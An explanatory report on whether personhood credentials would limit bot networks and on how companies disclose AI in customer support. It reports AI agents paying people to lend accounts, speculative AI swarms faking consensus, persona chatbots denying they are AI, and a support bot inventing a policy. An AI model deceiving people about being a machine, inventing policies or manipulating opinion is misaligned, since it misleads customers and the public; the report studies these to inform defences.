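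How easily bot operators can get credentials would probably depend more on the easiest place to get one than on the average place. If a social network accepts credentials from 100 countries and other users can't see which country an account's credential came from, an operator will go to the country with the cheapest or most corrupt issuer. Showing the country would help, as it seems to on Telegram, but it would also reduce the privacy that the credentials are meant to protect.

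South Korea's experience counts against the hope that verified people will behave well. A personhood credential would give rude commenters even less reason to hold back than the Korean law did, since no website would know their names. It should be less vulnerable to data theft, because websites would hold no registration numbers, though the issuer would still have to protect whatever data it used to recognise applicants. China's experience is harder to apply, because Weibo's users knew that the authorities could trace them, while a well-designed credential would make that impossible. But people who don't understand or trust the cryptography might still keep quiet.

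If X and Reddit ever publish their checks, the results will show how many suspicious accounts have a person available to look at a camera, but not how many accounts each person has. A network could find that out by requiring credentials in one country first, while a team like NATO's kept buying fake accounts both there and in a similar country without the requirement. If accounts became more expensive and disappeared sooner only where the requirement applied, that would be much stronger evidence than any now available.

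## How bot networks would adapt to a personhood requirement

Since no large social network has required personhood credentials, the case for doing so rests on an argument:

1. An operator needs many accounts to have much influence.
2. Every account needs a credential.
3. Credentials are hard to get in bulk.
4. Therefore bot networks will shrink.

The argument is valid, but each premise is only partly true. People will rent out their credentials, some campaigns need seven accounts rather than 7,000, and an operator can move to a site that doesn't require credentials.

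### Getting hold of other people's credentials

In an ideal system, a person's first credential would be free and a second would be infinitely expensive. Real systems fall short, so *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring them by how much an attacker must pay for each credential after the first. AI does little to lower that price because a model can't create new people, but a bot operator can use existing people's credentials.

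The simplest way for a bot network to get personhood credentials is to rent them from real people. The holder keeps her credential and passes a check whenever the site requires one, while someone else runs the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever people can lend credentials secretly and a site sets no limit on accounts per credential. Porcelli lists people who sell the use of their own proofs among the adversaries of the Clear Human Web.

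Buying a credential outright is riskier for the buyer. If people can cancel a lost credential and get a new one, a seller can cancel the credential after being paid. The ability to cancel also makes stolen credentials less valuable. Sales still seem to happen. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites were offering World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30.

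On a network that allows one account per person, someone whose credential has been stolen will discover the theft when she tries to join and learns that she already has an account. Someone who never joins may never find out, so the most useful credentials to steal would probably belong to people who rarely go online.

Other holders may be coerced. An employer, a relative or a party official can demand a person's credential or tell her how to use it. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) proposes giving people a moment of enforced privacy when they collect tokens at a public event, so that nobody can supervise them. Ford argues that this could address both coercion and bribery, though a person who wants the money can still hand over her token afterwards.

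A dishonest issuer is the most serious threat, because it can supply credentials without needing any real people. For small events, Ford suggests that the organisers publish a list of the tokens they gave out, so that everyone present can compare its length with the number of people in the room. Nobody can do this for a whole country. If an official in a country of 100 million people sells 10,000 credentials for invented citizens, the total rises by only 0.01%. The government that issues the credentials may also be running the influence campaign. A social network could stop accepting that country's credentials, but this would also shut out the country's real citizens.

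### Idena's hired humans

The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, the network whose members all solved puzzles at the same hour. Every one to three weeks, they had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each made of photographs that formed a story in one order but made no sense in another. They earned cryptocurrency for this, usually worth $2 to $14 per session. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots passed between August 2019 and May 2022, and that very few people could manage two accounts at once.

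Idena also discouraged account sales. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked earnings at any time, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key therefore had a reason to destroy the account as soon as the buyer paid.

Operators responded by getting people to prove every few weeks that they were human. The operators controlled the accounts, took the rewards and, at best, paid the participants a wage in local currency. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 paid participants. An Indonesian operator had over 1,400 accounts, and images from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part.

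By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. If the network was still near its April peak of 15,778 accounts, the 23 operators controlled roughly 6,300, an average of about 270 each.

Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this from Idena's public transaction records. In each of the 31 largest groups of accounts, members acted at the same moments and their earnings went to the same wallet, which suggests that one party held all of the group's keys. Money also moved between some of the groups, so they counted 23 operators rather than 31. The true share may well be higher than 40%, because the analysis left out 84 smaller groups that held over a fifth of the accounts. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman owns some of its currency, which gives them a reason to play down the capture rather than exaggerate it.

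It is less certain how many holders knew what they had given away. The paper concludes that most were "puppets", partly because nobody advertised account management as a service and nobody complained about being cheated, but some holders may simply have liked the arrangement. Whether they knew matters a great deal to the holders, but it makes no difference to a social network that wants to count independent users, because one operator controls hundreds of accounts either way.

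Unlike a social network, Idena paid people to take part, so the income from each rented account covered its rent. Operators would have less reason to build such groups around a credential that comes with no reward, and they would have to pay the holders out of a campaign's budget. But the sums were small. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median wages at $2.18 an hour in Russia and 72 cents in Indonesia, so a few dollars for half an hour's work was attractive there.

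### When software does the hiring

Idena's operators had to find their recruits themselves. Since February 2026, a marketplace called RentAHuman.ai has let AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 tasks posted there over about two weeks. Of these, 99 were posted through software channels, which people can also use. The median offer across all tasks was $25 per worker.

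Several tasks asked people to lend their identity or their accounts in some way:

| Task | Typical offer per worker |
|---|---|
| Follow an account on social media | $1 |
| Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link and pass its identity check | $3–5 |
| Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12–15 |
| Supply a verified account on a financial platform | $150 |

The identity check job at the cryptocurrency exchange is probably the closest match to a credential check on a social network, and it paid far less than the $25 median. But that employer wanted a referral bonus, and the worker could presumably keep her account. Handing an account to a stranger is riskier, so people might ask for more money.

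These are offers rather than completed sales. Employers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places they advertised, and 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no recorded worker. One researcher followed an Instagram page for a task and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. The marketplace is therefore weak evidence that an operator could get 10,000 people to lend their credentials, though it is better evidence that he no longer needs criminal contacts to start looking. One request for Gmail accounts attracted 87 applicants on an ordinary public website.

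The workers couldn't tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled nearly every employer as human, including those that used the software channels. The site could also have blocked much of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, including one for requests to create accounts, which flagged 52 tasks with only one mistake. The rules would work less well once the site used them, because employers would learn to reword their requests.

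### What 10,000 accounts might cost

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an operator wants 10,000 accounts on a network that asks only for a phone code. At 10 cents each, roughly the average price for several large platforms, he pays $1,000 once. If the network requires credentials instead, he has to rent them for as long as the campaign lasts. With *N* accounts, a limit of *q* accounts per person and a rent of *r* per person in each period,

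people needed = *N* ÷ *q*, and cost per period = *r* × *N* ÷ *q*.

The table's $25 rent comes from the marketplace's median offer, and its $2 rent comes from the low end of Idena's rewards. Neither is a market price for a rented credential, because no such market exists yet on any scale.

| | People needed | Cost at $25 each | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account per person | 10,000 | $250,000 | $20,000 |
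| Five accounts per person | 2,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 |

If the rental period is a month, a government could afford even $250,000. But a rent of $25 per account would ruin someone who sells votes on posts for two cents each, because every account would have to cast 1,250 paid votes a month to cover it. At a rent of $2, each account would need only 100, and the business might survive.

The number of people needed is a firmer obstacle than the cost of paying them, because it doesn't depend on what they charge. Ten thousand people is about seven times the Indonesian operator's 1,400 accounts and nearly two-thirds of Idena's membership at its peak. Someone has to recruit them, pay them and get them to respond when the network requires a new check.

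The number of accounts allowed per person matters just as much. People have good reasons to want a second account, for example to keep their job separate from their hobbies. But a limit of five accounts cuts a bot operator's bill by four-fifths compared with a limit of one, and few ordinary users would miss a fourth or fifth account.

Frequent checks would force bot operators to keep paying the people whose credentials they rent. If a network checks credentials only at signup, an operator can pay the holder once and never contact them again. If it checks every month, he has to pay each time, and at $25 a check an account costs $300 a year. Frequent checks don't stop renting, which happened on Idena even though it checked its members at least every three weeks, but they do rule out one-time payments, the cheapest arrangement.

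### Bans that follow the person

An operator can replace a banned account for 10 cents when a platform verifies accounts by phone code. Personhood credentials let the platform refuse a banned person who tries to return, so each ban reduces the number of people the operator can use.

Suppose the operator has 2,000 people with five accounts each, and the social network catches 10% of his accounts every month. If it bans only those accounts, he loses 1,000 in the first month, and the same people can open replacements. If it bans a person and all five of her accounts when it catches one, each person has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding a ban that month. The operator then loses about 820 people and 4,100 accounts.

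His rent hardly changes, since he pays for 2,000 people each month anyway. But he has to find 820 new people every month, so he needs about 11,000 different people for a year-long campaign. With one account per person, he would need about 21,000. Bans that follow the person therefore make the five-account limit less useful to him, because it cuts the number of people he needs over the year by about half instead of by four-fifths.

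A scheme that depends on 11,000 strangers is also hard to keep secret. If one recruit in 1,000 reports it, the social network will receive 11 reports a year. Its staff can also sign up to lend their own credentials, much as one of the marketplace researchers applied for a task, and see which accounts use them.

These bans only work if the network can detect the bot accounts. Someone whose credential is stolen could lose access because of something a stranger posted, so she would need a way to appeal. The bans also conflict with privacy, because a network that can't see which accounts belong to the same person can't ban all five at once unless the designers add a cryptographic way to carry the ban across. A banned person who can get a credential from a second issuer may be able to return with that one.

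### Campaigns that need only a few accounts

Some kinds of manipulation, such as fake petitions and bought votes, require many accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the threat of fabricated agreement. People adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent accounts can be persuasive even if no single post is. Harassment works similarly, because a journalist who gets 5,000 abusive messages from different accounts will take them for public anger. A personhood requirement would make all these tactics more expensive.

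A large number of accounts doesn't guarantee influence. In the Russian operation on Twitter before the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues caution that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. Other campaigns need very few accounts. The AI-written comments on Change My View, for example, persuaded people one conversation at a time.

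Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 show how much an operator can do without a large bot network. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian group that set up a fake institute called the Social Research Center. The group hired people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and their own research made up much of what the institute published. The group also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

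The same Russian group described an operation that did not require a large number of fake accounts. It said it had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

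The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also wrote batches of social media comments, but these got few likes, views or replies. Renting a personhood credential for each journalist, at $25 apiece, would cost $175. Even an outlet that allowed only one author account per person would not have detected the false identities, because a personhood credential confirms that a writer is a real person but doesn't verify her name or career.

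OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The comparison covers only a few campaigns, all of which used ChatGPT and were caught. Much of what we know about them comes from reports that the Russian operatives wrote for their superiors, and NPR notes that the operatives sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. Still, if a personhood requirement made fake accounts more expensive, operators could spend their money on placing stories instead, as some campaigns already have.

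### Real people, stolen accounts and unchecked places

An operator may not need to control an account if its owner already says what the operator wants said. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a real influencer who criticised the United States. The influencer would pass any check for personhood. A personhood requirement would limit how many admirers the operator could invent, but a few may be enough to encourage an influencer.

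A bot operator can also pay real people to post machine-written text from their own accounts. Each would hold a valid credential and follow the rules for using it, except for not disclosing the payment. The $1 offers for following an account suggest that small actions are cheap to buy. Platforms would find this harder to police than rented accounts, because a paid poster may spend the rest of the day using the same account to talk to her friends.

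Stolen accounts would probably become more valuable, because they come with a history, followers and, under a requirement, a credential that somebody has already checked. The incentive to steal them would be especially strong if the social network exempted accounts opened before the rule began. Checking the credential again when someone logs in from a new device would protect the owner, unless the thief has stolen the credential too.

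Operators can also use sites that don't check users or posts. One of the invented Iranian journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before they appear. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are unpleasant to use and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think its main audience is the crawlers that collect training data for language models. If so, its claims could reach people through a chatbot's answers without passing through a social media account.

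This displacement is a success for the social network that introduces the requirement, but only a partial one for the public. How much the public benefits depends on how many people read the places that don't require proof of personhood.

### AI swarms

Much recent concern is about malicious AI swarms. Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. By their definition, the agents also adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. They predict that swarms could stay in online communities for long periods and run millions of small experiments to find the wording that works best.

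A personhood requirement would leave a bot network with fewer accounts, but the bots running them would be just as skilled. Testing messages would take longer, since 50 accounts need 200 times as long as 10,000 to try the same number of messages if each account posts at the same rate. The requirement would hardly affect an agent that spends a year making friends in one forum.

The requirement would also change how operators spend their money. If running a convincing persona costs $1 a month in computing and renting its credential costs $25 a month, the credential makes up 96% of the bill, so an operator would have good reason to use better models and write more from each account. A social network could respond by limiting activity as well as accounts. If each person can post 20 replies a day, a rented account produces at most about 600 a month, and each reply costs the operator at least 4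 cents in rent.

So far, this is mostly prediction. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence in October that anyone is running fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and models supplying volume, translation and lasting personas. A personhood requirement would push operators further towards that arrangement, because they would need people to gain access to the platform. The October campaigns also fit this pattern. OpenAI said they closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier.

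The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since a swarm that worked as described would be hard to recognise. It also means nobody has observed how a swarm responds to any kind of identity check.

The same paper suggests that small networks may do more damage in some countries than in others. About 36% of people in the UN telecommunications agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Those online include many of the journalists, officials and teachers whose views reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth. An operator trying to fake a national consensus there has fewer real users to outnumber, so he may need fewer credentials.

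### Required for everyone, optional, or a weight in the ranking

A social network that requires a credential from every user limits the number of bot accounts most strictly. It also excludes people who can't get a credential or are afraid to, and it gives bot operators the strongest reason to rent credentials, because no account works without one.

An optional badge avoids the exclusion, but it doesn't limit the number of accounts without one. It helps only if readers or the network treat those accounts differently. Adler and colleagues mention labelling verified accounts, boosting them and letting users hide the rest. In discussing AI agents, they also borrow an argument from economics that if trustworthy people can easily prove something, those who stay silent start to look suspicious. The same reasoning applies to accounts, but it is fair only when nearly everyone can get a credential.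 Until then, the people who look suspicious will include refugees and dissidents.

A badge may also make a bot with a rented credential more convincing. Suppose a network has 900 people and 100 bots, so 10% of its accounts are bots. If half the people get a badge and the bots' operator rents ten credentials, only about 2% of the accounts with badges are bots.

| | People | Bots | Share that are bots |
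|---|---|---|---|
| With a badge | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| Without a badge | 450 | 90 | 17% |

Readers are right to trust the badge on average, but the operator can concentrate his ten accounts in one discussion. If ten other badged users are there, he controls half of the badged accounts, and readers who rely on the badge will be easier to mislead than if it didn't exist. The pro-Kremlin network that bought paid ticks on X evidently saw some value in looking verified. A "one account per person" badge at least has a narrower meaning than a "verified" badge, though readers may not notice the difference.

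The third option is to let anyone post but count only people with credentials when calculating likes, votes and rankings. This targets manipulation that depends on having many accounts.

Idena tried something similar with its own votes. From March 2021, accounts could openly join a group, which made them cheaper to run but left the group with a single vote. By May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts made up about 61% of the network but held only 2.4% of the votes. Independent accounts made up 27% of the network and held about 89% of the votes, which let them change the rules. The method worked because operators cared more about money than voting, so they were willing to declare their groups. Operators on a social network want the votes and would hide their groups, so the network would still have to look for accounts that act together.

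Weighting may also help ordinary people be heard. In a 2025 paper on swarms, Schroeder and colleagues warn that as machine-written posts fill people's feeds, readers and ranking systems may fall back on follower counts, official badges and fame, which would shift attention to celebrities and politicians. An unknown person could get a free personhood credential as easily as a famous one, which is true of few other signs of trust.

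Even with perfect weighting, an operator can rent credentials to vote. If he wants 500 votes on each of ten posts a month, he now pays $100 at two cents a vote. If each person could vote only once per post, he would need 500 credentials, which would cost $12,500 at $25 each. Few shops would spend that to promote a running shoe, but a government trying to influence an election might.

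## Whether a customer can tell that company support is a machine

A company that requires proof of personhood from every visitor can still answer them all with a chatbot, because the chatbot runs on the company's own systems and never has to pass the check. Verifying visitors therefore won't ensure that a person answers a support chat, though verifying the company's side could change what customers know about who or what is answering.

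Customers can't reliably tell whether company support is a machine, since models can pass as people in short chats, so they depend on the company to disclose it. A label at the start of a chat is shown to everyone, including people who wouldn't think to ask, but it is easy to overlook. An honest answer to "Are you a bot?" helps only those who ask, though it also works on the phone, where there is no screen for a label. A notice at handover tells the customer that a person has taken over from the bot, or the other way round, since the label shown at the start may no longer be accurate.

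A shop that gives its support bot a human persona can accidentally stop it from admitting that it is AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by asking whether they were AI, in 20 wordings and under 35 different sets of instructions. Most models nearly always admitted it when their instructions only told them to be a helpful assistant. When the instructions gave them a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most admitted it less than half the time. An instruction not to mention AI cut the rate below 1.5%, and the rate was still under 25% with an added rule to always disclose. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, and each conversation was a single question, so today's rates may be quite different. But a shop that gives its bot a human name to make it friendlier should check whether the bot still admits to being AI when a customer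 asks.

### Drafts, names and voices

Many support replies now come from a person and a model together. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, customers start with a chatbot and can move to an employee in the same window. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen employees an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted replies, which the employees could send, edit or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave better ratings, but customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days. For employees who previously had the best ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts.

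A customer in one of these chats is dealing with a person who can overrule the machine, even if the machine wrote every word. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) exempts such replies from disclosure if people have "properly reviewed and sent" them and are the customer's main contact. It is not enough that somebody could step in. California's law instead defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). An employee who presses "send" on every draft without reading it might keep the account outside that definition.

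Records of how many drafts a reviewer sends per hour could help test whether the review is real. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds for a 60-word draft, so she can read at most 240 of them in an hour. If she sent 1,000, she can't have reviewed them all.

A bot can have a human name without being deceptive. "Sam, our AI assistant" is clear enough, but "Sam" with a photograph of a smiling man is not. The Commission also considers the word "assistant" too vague on its own, since people have that job title.

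If a bot uses the cloned voice of an employee the customer has dealt with before, the customer may believe they are talking to a human, and to that employee in particular. For phone calls, the Commission recommends a spoken disclosure at the start and says a distinctive tone is not enough by itself. Cloning a real employee's voice would probably also fall under the AI Act's separate rule on labelling deepfakes.

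### What companies have to disclose

The EU's rule is the broadest now in force. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. A package of amendments that took effect six days earlier mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that the package also gave existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate, but did not delay the chatbot rule. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15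 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the other party is a machine. The Commission would limit this to cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. It says, for example, that a helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify if customers may mistake its replies for a person's. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. The bot must also say it is a machine if a customer asks. It will probably have to repeat the notice in riskier settings, which the Commission says include complaints handling. These are the Commission's interpretations, and the courts ultimately decide what the Act requires.

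The chatbot duty falls on the system's provider, which may be a software company rather than the shop that uses it. A shop that builds its own bot is the provider.

California's law is much narrower. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bans passing a bot off as human only when the aim is to deceive people about the content of its messages in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A support bot that poses as a person while it refuses a refund probably falls outside the ban, because it isn't selling anything. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

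Some other states go further. Aissist, which sells support bots, says chatbots in Maine and Utah can't legally pose as people if customers could be misled. Utah's general rule applies when a customer asks whether they're talking to a bot, while Maine's 2025 law requires a notice whenever a reasonable customer could mistake the bot for a person.

It is hard to tell how well companies follow such rules. Aissist cites a survey by the communications company Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, but only 22% of consumers said that it does. Some brands may be wrong about their bots. Customers may also overlook the labels, or be thinking of one company that didn't use any.

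### The right to reach a person

A customer who learns that she is talking to a machine may still have no way to reach a person. Spain's customer service law, published in the official gazette as BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), prohibits companies from using answering machines or similar systems as the only way to get help. A customer who contacts the company by phone or online can ask for a person at any time, and a chatbot must offer that option from the start. The person must reply in real time and identify themselves. An unhappy customer can then ask for a supervisor, and the company may not cut her off because of a long wait.

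The law covers providers of basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other companies with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million on the balance sheet, so a small online shoe shop would be exempt. Banks and phone companies follow their own sectors' rules first. KPMG (2026) gives December 28, 2026, as the deadline for companies to adapt, so it is too early to know how well the law works.

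One of its targets requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person, "on average", in under three minutes, which is looser than it sounds. If 80 of 100 customers wait one minute, 15 wait 13 minutes and five wait an hour, the fastest 95 wait an average of 2.9 minutes. On one reading, the company has met the target, although one customer in five waited at least 13 minutes.

### What happens when customers are told

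Companies have had a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), more than 6,200 customers received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed before the conversation that they were machines, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

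*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a larger field experiment that found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform had a voice bot call 11,000 drivers about jobs. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the bot said at the start that it was a chatbot. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech made them over 5.6% more likely to respond and over 10.1% more likely to show interest in accepting the job. The speech changes still helped when the bot disclosed its identity. The effect of disclosure may be smaller than in the sales calls largely because drivers have a reason to listen to an offer of work, whoever makes it.

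Neither result transfers easily to customer support. Both bots called people who hadn't asked to hear from them and who would lose little by hanging up. A customer with a missing parcel has started the conversation herself and needs an answer. If she learns that she is talking to a bot, she is probably more likely to ask for a person than to leave.

People also learn less from a label than they did in 2019. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy in late July 2026. In every group, including one that saw no label, 98% to 99% of people knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. The table shows how far each group moved towards the bot's position on a 100-point scale.

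| What people saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the bot's instructions to persuade them | 6.3 points |

In the political experiment, labelling the bot as AI made practically no difference to its influence, whereas revealing its purpose halved it. Participants were told about the bot's aim, its methods and its orders to hide them all at once, so it isn't clear which part of the information reduced its influence. A customer trying to cancel a subscription may well guess that the support agent is a machine, but she is less likely to know that the company has told it to make three offers before letting her cancel. If the political result carries over to customer support, a notice about those instructions would help her more than an AI label.

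Disclosing that people are involved also affects how customers behave. Some companies have employees step in, unseen, when a chatbot can't handle a request. In a field experiment and an online experiment, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (*More Than a Bot?*, 2023) found that customers who knew about the employees wrote to the chatbot more as if it were a person, because they wanted to make a good impression. As a result, the chatbot could handle fewer of their requests, and the employees had more work. A company that wants to keep costs down therefore has some reason to hide its employees' involvement as well as the chatbot's.

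Gnewuch and colleagues also cite a finding by Castelo and colleagues that disclosing a bot lowers customers' opinion of the service because they assume the company is cutting costs. A better explanation might change that. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment on whether callers accept a bot more readily when it tells them why the company uses AI.

Friendliness does not always fix a bad impression. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined asking an AI representative for help with an online order, and small talk about the flu season backfired. People may find it easier to accept a machine saying "um" than expressing concern about their health.

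Most of this research measures sales, opinions or workload, so it provides little evidence on whether disclosure changes how likely a company is to solve the customer's problem. Ratings can't show this either, since Alibaba's customers gave better ratings but did not return less often.

### Who answers for the bot's mistakes

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But it also linked to another page on the airline's website, which said passengers couldn't claim the reduction after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay.

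In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning isn't specific to airlines.

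The outcome of Moffatt's case didn't depend on whether he knew he was talking to a machine, but in the Cursor case of April 2025, customers' ignorance made matters worse. Users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", who said a new policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The reply spread online, and some users cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised. He said the company would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

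A label might have made users doubt Sam, but they would still have needed someone to confirm that the policy was invented. Liability for wrong answers protects customers who never notice a label, and it gives the company a reason to check its bot's answers.

### A "verified human" on the line

A company could also prove that its staff are people. Suppose an employee starts work by presenting a personhood credential and passing a face check. The company adds a signed statement that she belongs to its support team, and the customer's browser checks the credential and the statement before showing a "verified human" mark. The credential should come from an outside issuer, because otherwise the company could certify its own bots as human.

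An employee could pass the check and then let a bot write the replies, so the mark wouldn't show who wrote them. A new check for each chat would make this harder, as would showing customers how many other chats she has open. An employee with 200 open chats is there mainly to pass the check. Employees also need some protection from angry customers. A pseudonym could let a customer ask for the same employee again without learning her surname.

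Often a customer needs support that has the power to fix her problem more than she needs a human. An employee who can only read out the refund policy is no more useful to her than a bot. The company could sign a statement of what an employee or a bot may decide, such as refunds of up to $200. A customer who wants her money back might find that statement more useful than proof that she is talking to a human.

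If customers valued the human mark, companies would be tempted to charge for it. Suppose a company handles 100,000 support chats a month, and a chat costs 50 cents with a bot and $5 with a person. If every customer starts with the bot and 20% move on to a person, the company pays $150,000 a month. Each additional percentage point of customers who ask for a person adds $5,000. The company can limit this cost by improving the bot, hiding the button for reaching a person, or charging customers to talk to one.

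When Meta launched its paid verification subscription in 2023, it advertised access to a real person for account problems. Such an offer is defensible if subscribers get a shorter wait and everyone else can still reach a person for free. But if payment is the only way to reach a person, the company earns more when its free bot is worse. A customer disputing a $10 overcharge would also have to pay $5 for a chance to get it back.

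Spain's law bars the companies it covers from charging customers to reach a human. Customer service must be free, and companies may not earn extra income from it, directly or indirectly, at the customer's expense. A duty to disclose AI doesn't stop companies from charging for human support, and might even help them advertise it.

### Fake support

Criminals also pose as support staff. They set up a website that looks like a company's, get a false phone number into search results or reply to a complaint on social media, and then ask for a password or a payment. The customer needs to know whether she has reached the real company, and a "verified human" mark doesn't show that, because the thief may be a real person with a valid credential. Disclosure laws don't help much either, since a thief who uses a bot won't label it as one.

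A signature from the company would be more useful. It could work like device attestation with the roles reversed. The customer's app sends the random number, the shop's bot signs it, and the app displays the shop's name if the signature is valid. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets and its proposed business wallets could hold this kind of proof for AI agents, including what each agent is allowed to do.

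This would add little on the shop's own website, because the browser already checks a certificate for the site's address. It would help more in messaging apps and on social networks, where anyone can use the shop's name and logo. The signature has to cover the address or account the customer is connected to. Otherwise a thief could pass the random number to the shop's real bot, collect the signature and show it to the customer as his own.

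Phone calls are harder to protect. LegalExplain, an automated guide to Spanish law, describes a 2026 order that gives support lines their own range of numbers, so that customers can recognise them. This may help customers who are about to call a company, but it helps less when a scammer calls them, since he can often fake the number that appears on their screen.

Fake support is more likely to have no signature than a forged one, so customers have to notice that the signature is missing. But a missing signature is a useful warning only once nearly every company signs. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 support contacts are fake, and none of the fakes are signed. If companies sign 10% of genuine contacts, about 900 contacts have no signature, and only about 1% of those are fake. If companies sign 99% of genuine contacts, about 20 have no signature, and half of those are fake.

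A valid signature would show where a message came from, but not whether it was true. The policy that Cursor's support bot invented would have carried a valid signature, because it came from the company's real support system. Signed replies would still help customers prove later what a bot had promised them, since screenshots like the one Moffatt used as evidence are easy to fake.

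## What happens when support asks the customer for proof

A company running a support chat has doubts about the customer too. If someone writes "I've lost my password, please change the email address on my account", the message may come from the customer, from a thief, or from a program that has sent the same sentence to 300 shops. The company can ask for proof, but a check that stops the program may not stop the thief.

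### What a bot can gain from a support chat

Every reply costs the company money, even when a machine writes it. In the earlier example, a chat with the company's chatbot costs 50 cents, plus $5 if a person takes over. At those prices, a program that opens 10,000 chats costs the company $5,000, or $15,000 if it asks for a person in a fifth of them. The program's operator may not mean any harm, and may be copying the shop's prices by asking about one product after another, or using its chatbot as a free language model.

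Refunds are a more direct target. Suppose a shop refunds missing parcels worth up to $30 without asking for evidence, because an investigation would cost more than the refund. An operator with 200 accounts can place one $30 order on each, report every parcel missing, collect $6,000 in refunds, and keep the goods.

Account takeover probably does the most damage to any one customer. Support has to help people who have forgotten their passwords, so a thief who can pass for one of them in a support chat gets into the account without a password, even if the shop's login page is secure.

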